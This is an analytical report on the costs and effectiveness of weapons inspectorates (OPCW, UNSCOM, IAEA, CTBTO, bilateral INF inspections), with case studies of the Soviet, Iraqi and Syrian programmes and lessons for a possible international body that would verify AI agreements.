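Governments started preparing long before the treaty took effect. During the negotiations, several held trial inspections at their own chemical plants, which showed diplomats what inspectors could learn and what companies wanted to protect. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993. The following month the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague, with a provisional secretariat to write procedures, choose equipment and recruit staff.

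The commission did not know when it would need its inspectors. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but no earlier than January 1995. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, and the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. If the commission had hired all its inspectors for the earliest date, it would have paid them for more than two years with nothing to inspect, but waiting until the treaty took effect would have left nobody trained to check the first declarations.

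It did this by employing a small core staff for most of the period and training the first large group of inspectors in the final months. More than 100 recruits, including chemists, engineers and munitions specialists, took a common course and then specialist training, and practised at real facilities that member states made available. The first inspections began in June 1997, about five weeks after the treaty took effect.

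Such a start would cost fairly little today. The Inspections programme costs about €157,000 a post, including travel and equipment. At that rate, training 100 recruits for five months would cost around €6.6 million, not counting instructors or recruitment. An AI body might need longer, since few people in any country have inspected data centres for treaty compliance. It could save time by holding trial inspections while diplomats were still negotiating.

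### A decade of frozen budgets

For years, members held the OPCW to zero nominal growth, which kept its budget at the same cash figure while inflation reduced what it could buy. At 2% inflation, a frozen budget buys 18% less after ten years. Dutch consumer prices rose by about 10% in 2022 alone, as much as they would in nearly five years at 2%. The 2024 performance report describes "over a decade of lost purchasing power" and calls the effect of the policy unsustainable.

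Members agreed to a significant budget increase for 2024–2025. The regular programmes cost €79.7 million in the 2024 budget and €82.1 million in the revised draft for 2025. In that draft, assessed contributions rose by 7% to €80,016,754. Much of the increase went to paying existing staff properly, with adjustments for inflation, which may explain why inspections did not return to their earlier level.

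Assessed contributions for 2026 are €80,016,754, the same as in the 2025 draft, and the OPCW expects to use leftover funds to keep them at that level in 2027. Money for verification in 2026 is about 2% lower than in the 2025 draft, before accounting for inflation.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year. It completed 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The 210 approved for 2026 are more than in any of those three years but fewer than the 241 that members decided in 2023 to restore. The pandemic explains the original drop, but it is a poor explanation for staying below 241 in 2026.

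India, whose large chemical industry receives some of these visits, wanted all 241. Its delegation to the OPCW argued in an October 2025 statement, *Administrative and Financial Matters*, that this was possible even with zero nominal growth in the budget. India proposed using leftover funds from 2024 if money ran short in 2027. In a November statement, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the delegation also asked for administrative savings. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* also welcomed the planned return to 241 in 2027.

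India's case looks strong on cost. At €31,000 each, the missing 31 inspections would cost just under €1 million, or 1.2% of the budget. Staffing may be the harder constraint, because an inspectorate that has shrunk can't add experienced inspectors as soon as members approve more inspections.

The shortage of staff also delayed upgrades to the OPCW's information systems. By the end of 2024 it had completed 40% of an upgrade to the system that holds industry declarations, against a target of 60%. It had paused an upgrade of its analysis software in the middle of that year. Such projects are tempting to postpone because delaying them doesn't immediately reduce the number of inspections, but inspectors then choose sites and prepare visits with older tools.

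Members have also disagreed about how large the organisation should be. Uzumcu (2024), a former director-general, recalled that some countries wanted to shrink the secretariat once members had destroyed their stockpiles, leaving a limited staff for industry inspections and training. Watching weapons being destroyed takes a lot of inspectors' time, so the secretariat may need fewer of them when that work ends. But a smaller staff has fewer experts to send if someone uses chemical weapons again.

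### Late payment

In November 2025, 32 OPCW members, about one in six, were in arrears on their contributions to its approved budget. Members are supposed to pay within 30 days of receiving the bill, but the OPCW has no practical way to make a powerful country do so.

Money that members pay after the end of the year comes too late for that year's inspections and can leave the OPCW short of cash. The OPCW records it as part of a surplus, which members can spend on something else two years later. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million. Members put about half of it into security, partly to finish improvements that began after demonstrators broke into the headquarters in 2021.

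The OPCW covers temporary cash gaps from its Working Capital Fund, whose target for 2026–2027 is €8 million to €9 million, according to the OPCW budget decision. At €82.9 million a year, the organisation spends about €1.6 million a week, so a full reserve would last between five and six weeks. In June 2022, the organisation warned that payments were behind forecast and that it might have to draw on the fund (OPCW, 2022).

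The problem became much worse in 2026. By mid-October the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, according to a Washington Post report cited in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). On 23 November the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the annual budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that Dallafior blamed the shortfall largely on the United States and had told staff that operations would pause in December. Work to destroy munitions in Syria might also have to stop. She warned that operations could halt from 1 January to avoid running up bills the organisation could not pay, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

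A quarter of the budget is about €21 million, more than twice the full reserve. The United States' share of assessed contributions is roughly 22%, or €17.6 million. If it had still paid only a fifth of that by late November, it owed about €14 million, two thirds of the €21 million gap.

The OPCW would need a reserve of about 11 weeks' spending, roughly twice its present target, to keep working through a year in which the United States paid nothing. If the members of an AI body paid according to the size of their AI industries, the United States could owe half the budget, and the body would need a reserve of six months' spending to cover the same loss.

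## Cases that tested the two regimes

The chemical weapons inspectorate costs about 60 times as much as the biological convention's support unit, and governments take its findings much more seriously. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria each ran a large secret weapons programme that later came to light. The people who investigated them had very different budgets, legal rights and help from the host government, so comparing the three cases gives a rough test of whether money explains the inspectorate's credibility.

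### The Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then expanded its weapons work. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products while several of its institutes developed weapons. The programme, including the military's own laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people.

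In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable to outsiders because people can die from eating livestock infected with anthrax. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, it received the same account and had no means of compelling a fuller one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, was among the Western scientists who found the Soviet account plausible.

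Insiders revealed most of the truth. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had thought. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States that year and supplied more detail.

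Meselson took a small team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had removed the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes. The researchers interviewed victims' families and worked out where each victim had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the compound, and animals had died in villages along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

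This inquiry cost very little by the standards of arms control, but the same academics with the same money could not have done it in 1980, because the Soviet authorities kept foreigners out of Sverdlovsk. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to open sites to one another, but Russia never let visitors into its main military biological laboratories, and the visits had gradually stopped by the mid-1990s.

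### How UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological programme

Iraq had signed the Convention but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure that it did. Inspectors could go to any site without notice, take samples and question staff. Iraq also had to provide them with free premises and unrestricted radio and satellite links, rights that the United Nations later described as essential to the work. An embargo on Iraqi oil stayed in place until the Council was satisfied, so obstructing the inspectors prolonged Iraq's loss of oil revenue.

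UNSCOM was also large for a body that dealt with a single country. The United Nations (1994) reported 41 staff in the Executive Chairman's office, 23 in Bahrain and 69 in Baghdad, for a total of 133. The OPCW has 103 people on its inspection teams for the whole world. *U.N. Panel with Important Task of Watching Iraq Is Nearly Broke* (1993), a Deseret News column, cited sources who said UNSCOM had spent nearly $80 million by late 1993. Over some 32 months, that is $30 million a year, or around $65 million at today's prices. The OPCW's present verification budget is a good deal smaller, at €33.2 million.

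Even this leaves out what governments lent. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for UNSCOM, and Germany provided helicopters. Britain had 15 people working for it in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995), and British support totalled £6.2 million over seven years (Hansard, 1998). The UN had hoped to pay for the inspections by selling Iraqi oil, but it could not reach agreement with Iraq, so UNSCOM depended on voluntary contributions, which were unreliable.

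For four years Iraq insisted that it had done only limited biological research. Suspicion centred on Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed. Inspectors had access to the plant but still disagreed about it. After one inspection in 1994, a team's internal report concluded that the plant could not be used to produce biological weapons, a conclusion that, according to CBW Events, infuriated some of the team's own members and UNSCOM's biological analysts.

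Bookkeeping produced the breakthrough in this case. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed all its information and, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) recounts, tried to draw up a material balance of Iraq's equipment and growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. To do this, inspectors take what a country imported, subtract what it can show it used and what is still in store, and ask about the rest. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of media, far more than its hospitals could need, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. UNSCOM depended on other governments and the companies that had made the sales for the import figures, because Iraq was not going to volunteer them. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and reached what the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's later investigation into the Iraq war, quotes as a "firm assessment" that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally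 wrong.

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of October 1995 describes how Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme in stages that summer. On 1 July, Iraqi officials acknowledged an offensive programme but denied putting any agent into weapons. In early August they handed over a supposedly complete disclosure that repeated the denial, and threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run much of the weapons work, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August, UNSCOM took possession of a large cache of documents.

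The order of events suggests that UNSCOM and Kamel each contributed to the discovery, though people sometimes credit Kamel with all of it. UNSCOM had established that the programme existed, and Iraq had conceded it, five weeks before he defected. Iraq admitted to the weapons only once its leaders had to assume that he would talk.

The same documents showed that UNSCOM had also been wrong in areas where it had felt more confident. In June 1995 its chairman had told the Council that the bulk of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was done. Two months later it emerged that Iraq had hidden a much larger programme to make the nerve agent VX. Iraq had also claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles on its own when the true number was 83, and had used the inflated figure to conceal that it was building missile engines. UNSCOM's previous six-monthly report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*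 of April 1995, had described 41 cameras at 15 missile-related sites and 182 tagged pieces of equipment. Cameras and tags can show what happens to known equipment at known sites, but they could not show that Iraq's account of its past work was false.

Iraq began stonewalling again in February 1996, according to the Washington Institute, and the inspectors left for good in December 1998. After the American-led invasion of 2003, search teams found no stockpiles. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of most of Iraq's declared chemical weapons, mainly from 1992 to 1994, and Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991. UNSCOM could prove that material was missing, but could not tell whether Iraq had hidden it, used it or poured it away. An inspector who finds 5,000 AI chips missing from a register would face a similar problem.

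### The destruction of the declared chemical stockpiles

The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, everything that eight countries had declared. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together some 94% of the total. Inspectors stayed at each destruction plant around the clock while it was running. They counted arriving munitions, watched the process directly and on camera, and checked measurements of how much agent the plant had destroyed.

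The owners paid nearly all of the cost. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons and finished in 2023, 11 years after its final treaty deadline. If the OPCW's budget averaged €70 million a year over the 26 years to 2023, it spent about €1.8 billion in total, or around a twentieth of the American total. Verification was cheap in this case because both large owners wanted to get rid of ageing weapons they had already declared.

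The achievement covers only the weapons that countries declared. Libya's new government announced in 2011 that Muammar Gaddafi had kept back some mustard gas and shells. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

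### Syria under Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

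OPCW inspectors soon doubted Syria's declaration. Samples from a military research site, for example, contained traces of chemicals that Syria had trouble explaining. A Declaration Assessment Team examined these discrepancies from 2014 and raised 26 formal issues. Only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

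The OPCW also had to investigate new attacks. From 2014 its Fact-Finding Mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used, but it had no mandate to say who had used them. From 2015 a joint body with the UN identified those responsible, including the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the joint body's renewal in 2017, and OPCW members then voted by 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own Investigation and Identification Team.

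This work is slow. The team published its fifth report in January 2026, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita almost ten years earlier. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the team spent 21 months on the case and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder, which injured 35 people.

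None of this forced Assad to reveal what he had kept. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. The then director-general described the period as 11 years of "obstruction by the former regime" in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025).

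Still, the staff did valuable work by telling governments, month after month, that they could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. A weaker body might have run out of money to pursue the question, or accepted the declaration to end the matter. China and Russia have both complained about how long the question stayed open.

### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. OPCW teams began deploying in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information on more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. By March 2026 its teams had visited 20 of them, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. The new authorities had handed over around 100,000 documents by October 2026 (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*).

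The largest find came in May 2026, when a team searching undeclared sites in the coastal and central regions discovered dozens of bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In June, Syria added a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents and empty munitions to its declaration. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first such operation since 2014. In early November, they identified what they believe is production or weapons equipment, Syria's state news agency reported (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

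Evidence can disappear even when the host government cooperates. In August 2025 experts from Syria's former regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to delay their visit because nobody could guarantee their safety. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found pieces at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation. Seven weeks later, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel forced the whole team to leave the country temporarily.

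At 20 locations a year, a first visit to 100 would take five years, before any return visits. More money would plainly help here, since a second team with its own vehicles and guards could cut that to two and a half years. Yet members decided that voluntary contributions should pay for most of the mission. The OPCW's 2026 budget provides €438,498 for it, about 0.5% of the total. In September the American representative said that the trust fund now covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The warning two months later that work in Syria might stop shows the weakness of this arrangement. A full mission fund presumably doesn't help much if the regular budget can't pay the inspectors and laboratory staff.

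Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a 100% accurate declaration is possible, partly because Israeli air strikes hit known chemical sites after Assad fell (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Russia still disputes the OPCW's work, although the discovery of undeclared bombs counts against its position. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the organisation had long ago compromised itself and that its findings needed careful checking. In September, Russia argued that the matter could have ended years earlier if the OPCW had acted in good faith.

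### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects a secret site can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory. The target country gets as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands and has no right to refuse, though it can cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council can stop a visit only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours.

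As far as the public record shows, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW trains and certifies inspectors for this task, and many governments thought that Syria was hiding weapons, so neither a lack of resources nor a lack of suspicion explains this. A more likely reason is that the accuser takes most of the risk. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may have given away an intelligence source, while the suspect gains a clean report and can demand an inspection in return. The target also has up to 108 hours after the team lands before it must let inspectors inside the perimeter.

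The OPCW cannot begin an inquiry by itself, however capable its staff. Its director-general told members in March 2026 that reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war were a serious concern, but that the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". In Ukraine, OPCW experts have made three technical visits at the government's request. The resulting reports confirmed a riot-control agent in battlefield samples, but the team that names attackers has a mandate only for Syria. The laboratories and much of the expertise already exist, but member states would have to decide to extend that mandate to Ukraine.

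### Did the money make the difference?

| Case | Resources | Right to enter | Host government | What investigators established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1972–1989 | No inspectorate | None | Hostile | Suspicions only |
| Iraq, 1991–1995 | 133 staff; about $30 million a year | Any site, without notice | Hostile, but under an oil embargo | A secret programme; the weapons only after a defection |
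| Syria, 2014–2024 | Part of the OPCW's staff and budget | Broad in law, limited in practice | Hostile, with Russian protection | Chemical attacks and a false declaration, but not the hidden bombs |
| Syria since 2025 | Similar budget, plus gifts | Broad | Cooperative | Undeclared bombs, rockets and chemicals |

Money clearly contributed to the results in Iraq. Without full-time analysts, UNSCOM could not have traced tonnes of growth media through foreign sales records, and a part-time roster of experts would have struggled to keep up four years of visits. But the other cases in the table are hard to explain by money. A well-paid staff would have made no difference at Sverdlovsk in 1979, because it would have had no right to go there. The OPCW's budget, adjusted for inflation, was much the same before and after December 2024, but its results in Syria were completely different.

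Money mostly improves the chance that inspectors recognise a violation once they are in the right place. Better analysts and outside records help a great deal when inspectors get in but misread what they see, as they did when they visited Al Hakam and judged it harmless. A larger budget does not help if inspectors cannot get in at all, as in the Soviet Union.

Some would say that states fund what they already agree on, and that an organisation looks strong because its members settled the important questions before they paid for it. The history of the chemical treaty supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, nearly three years before the treaty opened for signature. They never reached a comparable understanding about inspections for biological weapons, as the American rejection of the protocol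 in 2001 confirmed, so there was no inspection system to fund.

But an institution that already has staff, a budget and a voting rule can outlast the political agreement that created it, at least for some years. The OPCW's work in Syria continued after Russia turned against it because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a two-thirds majority decide when consensus fails. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention act by consensus, so one objection can stop them. The unpaid American dues of 2026 may show the limits of an established institution's durability.

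Another explanation is that chemical weapons are easier to find than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them, along with bunkers and special munitions, and they leave residues. In August 2025 inspectors in Syria sampled corroded barrels buried in the soil and still found a chemical warfare agent. The cloud over Sverdlovsk may have weighed less than a gram, and a government can destroy its bacteria and grow more from a single vial. This must explain part of the difference between the two treaties, but not all of it, since Iraq concealed its VX programme from a large inspectorate for four years and Assad kept bombs hidden for more than a decade. Biological programmes can also need bulky supplies, and UNSCOM found one by looking for its growth media. For AI the bulky supplies would be chips, though a finished model would be easier to hide, like the vial of bacteria.

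Iraq, Sverdlovsk and Sudan are good evidence that legal access matters more than money, but Assad's Syria complicates the argument. Syria's obligations to the inspectors were the same before and after his fall, and the OPCW has stressed that they bind the country whoever governs. The difference was whether the people in charge obeyed them. Iraq did not want to obey either, but the embargo penalized refusal, and the Security Council was united enough to keep it in place. Russia shielded Assad from comparable pressure. A right of entry therefore seems to work only if the host is willing or someone can punish it for refusing.

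These comparisons separate some causes better than others. The change in Syria comes closest to an experiment, since the treaty and the organisation stayed the same while the government changed. But travel also became safer once most of the fighting ended, and former officials had less to fear from talking. No case isolates the effect of money. Nobody has doubled an inspectorate's budget while keeping its legal rights and the host's attitude the same, and Iraq's inspectors had both generous resources and sweeping powers while the country was under an embargo. Meselson's team comes closest to a test of access without money. It succeeded on a small budget, but only after the government had admitted the main point, and it had a date and a place to start from.

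The sample is also biased, because it includes only programmes that came to light, all of which involved defectors and fallen governments. A programme that has stayed secret would look exactly like compliance, and so would one that a government never started for fear of inspectors. The sample may therefore overstate how well both regimes worked by missing secret programmes, and understate how well the one with inspectors worked by missing programmes it deterred.

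## What other inspectorates cost

Checking one site for a year costs from less than €10,000 to about €1 million, depending on the method. The OPCW inspects many factories but visits each one rarely. Nuclear inspectors return to the same plants several times a year, and the nuclear test ban organisation relies on sensors. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other without an international body.

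### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons, work it calls safeguards. Each plant's operator keeps accounts of its material, which the government reports to the agency. Inspectors count and measure the material and compare it with the accounts. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloth swabs and send them to laboratories that can measure the enrichment of a single speck of uranium. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites under agreements with 190 states.

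The agency bases its effort at each site largely on how much material would matter and how quickly a government could misuse it. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount needed to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The "timeliness goal" is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that this much is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
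| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A government could turn it into bomb parts within days or weeks, so an annual visit would come far too late. Low-enriched uranium needs months of further work before it can be used this way. The agency also considers what else a country has and does, so it may visit similar plants more often in one country than in another.

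Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. Suppose one holds 1,000 cans, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. A thief would have to empty 25 cans to obtain a significant quantity. If an instrument always recognises an empty can, the number of cans to check is approximately

n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

where N is the number of cans, d is the number emptied and P is the detection probability the inspectors want. For a 90% chance they have to check 88 cans, while a 20% chance takes only nine. If each can held 5 kg, the thief would need just five of them, and a 90% chance would require checking 369.

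Sampling therefore works best when a violation has to involve many items. It suits AI less well, because a forbidden training run might occupy a single building. If one of 100 data centres is in violation (d = 1), inspectors would have to visit 90 of them for a 90% chance of reaching the right one. Annual visits could also miss a training run of 87 days, like the one in the earlier example of 20,000 chips, because it could start and finish between them.

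The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 is €171.4 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Its safeguards department has about 900 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. Spread over 1,300 sites, the budget comes to about €132,000 a site.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that Massimo Aparo, the head of the department, said inspectors had spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2023 figure gives roughly €12,200 per field day. The agency's count of calendar days normally includes travel and rest, so a day inside a plant costs more. On these numbers, a site receives an average of about 11 field days a year. If there are 280 inspectors, each spends an average of around 50 days a year in the field.

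These unit costs exclude most headquarters costs. The IAEA spends another €94.6 million on management, legal advice, buildings and similar services for all its programmes. Adding a proportionate share for safeguards, about €47 million, would raise the cost to €168,000 a site and €15,600 a field day. An AI body with no other programmes would have to pay for all such services itself.

Only 40% of the verification budget goes to the three divisions that carry out inspections. About a third goes to equipment (€25.0 million), computer systems (€18.2 million) and laboratory analysis (€12.6 million). These amounts include staff pay. Another €14.4 million pays for analysing information, including satellite images.

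The budget also lists €40.2 million of verification work that the agency would like to do in 2026 but can't afford without donations. Half of this is for the same equipment, computers and laboratories. Members considered a budget that kept pace with inflation but agreed on zero nominal growth, as the OPCW's members did for years. The agency's members also pay late. The EU expressed strong concern that €124.2 million in regular contributions, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, was outstanding.

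### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, detects them mainly from a distance. Its planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth type of station collects radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna combines the signals, works out where an event happened and sends the results to member governments.

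The CTBTO's network had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the organisation's 325 staff, 103 worked in the data centre and 78 on the station network. Another 33 prepared for on-site inspections, which nobody can request until the treaty takes effect. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO's costs are therefore close to those of a body that verifies compliance with sensors alone.

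The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, or about €128 million at the July 2025 exchange rate. The stated total of $139.3 million counts a euro as equal to a dollar. The budget comes to €436,000 for each certified station, over three times what the IAEA spends per site. The figure would be higher if it included everything host countries pay, since they are responsible for running and maintaining the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network.

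From 1997 to 2025 the organisation had $3.15 billion, of which $558 million was for installing and upgrading stations, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). For every dollar for stations, it had another $4.60 for everything else. The station money comes to about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations that existed in mid-2025, without adjusting for inflation.

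Sensors reduce travel costs but need constant maintenance. More than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support in 2025, and the organisation is now deciding how to replace equipment that has passed its design life. In 2024 the main seismic stations delivered 88% of the data they should have, and the underwater stations delivered 85%. Members nonetheless froze the budget for 2026–2027, and both the organisation's advisers and the EU are concerned about how this will affect maintenance.

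The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, although no inspector went near the test site. An AI body could not get the same result by copying the design, because training runs, unlike underground explosions, do not produce seismic waves that instruments on other continents can detect. Most of its sensors would have to sit inside data centres, where the host could tamper with them.

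### Intensive monitoring of one country

In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA monitored the deal from January 2016. Inspectors could ask for daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz, where instruments continuously measured the level of enrichment. They tracked the production of uranium ore concentrate and of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2017 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran and had put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment.

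Amano told the agency's board in August 2015 that the additional work would cost €9.2 million a year, perhaps €12 million at today's prices. That excluded ordinary safeguards in Iran, for which the 2026 budget provides €10.5 million. The total is about €22.5 million a year, or about €1 million for each of the 23 locations that Iran declares and €7,500 for each of the 3,000 days in the field. The daily figure is below the agency's average, probably because other parts of the budget pay for much of the laboratory work and equipment.

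Even without the cost of monitoring the deal, Iran accounts for 15% of the money for the agency's three inspection divisions but less than 2% of the sites. With that cost included, the total was still under half of what UNSCOM cost in Iraq, after adjusting for inflation. Iran had accepted the monitoring in exchange for something it wanted, at least until the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran ended the additional access in February 2021.

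### Two governments inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A month later the US Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. In July and August 1988 its teams visited about 130 Soviet sites to compare the missiles there with the Soviet declaration, while Soviet teams visited around 30 sites on the American side. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles covered by the treaty.

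The agency had a few hundred staff in its early years and a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. If we assume, for a rough comparison, that it spent $50 million a year, that would be about $130 million today, or $1 million for each Soviet site. The money also paid for escorts to accompany Soviet inspectors in America and make sure they saw only what the treaty allowed.

Up to 30 of the American inspectors could be stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in central Russia, to check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the permitted SS-25, which has a similar first stage. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the monitoring lasted 13 years. Thirty inspectors at one site all year would spend 10,950 days there, more than three quarters of the field days that the IAEA spends each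 year on all its sites.

An arrangement between two governments avoids some of the problems of an international body. Each government pays its own inspectors, so unpaid dues can't stop the work, and nobody has to translate documents into six languages. But other countries have to trust what the two governments tell them. That may be acceptable for a narrow AI agreement between the United States and China, though such an arrangement would do little for the countries that signed the September 2026 call.

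### What drives the cost

| | Staff | Budget a year | Sites | Cost per site | Share spent on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW verification, 2026 | 211 posts (2025) | €33.2 million | About 5,000 liable to inspection | €6,600 (€158,000 per industry inspection) | – |
| IAEA safeguards, 2026 | About 900 | €171.4 million | 1,300 | €132,000 | 15%, or 33% with laboratories and computers |
| CTBTO, 2026 | 325 | €128 million | 293 stations | €436,000 | 15% (stations, 2025) |
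| Iran deal with ordinary safeguards, today's prices | 130–150 inspectors, not full-time | About €22.5 million | 23 | €1 million | – |
| US On-Site Inspection Agency, around 1989, today's prices | A few hundred | About €110 million (assumed) | About 130 | €0.9 million | – |

A dash means there is no reliable figure. The CTBTO's percentage is the share of its 2025 spending that came from the capital fund for stations.

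An inspectorate's cost depends little on how many sites it covers. The IAEA covers about a quarter as many sites as the OPCW but spends five times as much, mainly because it returns to its sites so often. In a typical year, OPCW inspectors visit one in 20 of the industrial sites on their list.

Two inspectors who visit a single site for two days once a year use four field days, which cost about €49,000 at the IAEA's average rate. Monthly visits would cost nearly €590,000. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night would take 2,190 eight-hour shifts a year. Ten full-time people could cover those shifts, and their salaries would come to about €1.6 million at the OPCW's €157,000 a post. The IAEA rate would give almost €27 million, which is far too high because resident inspectors do not fly in for each shift or need a new set of samples every day.

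Keeping inspectors on site continuously is therefore affordable at a handful of sites and very expensive at hundreds. The IAEA reduces visits by using cameras, seals and instruments that send data to its offices. This makes sense wherever the equipment costs less than the travel it replaces, but staff still have to maintain it and review its data.

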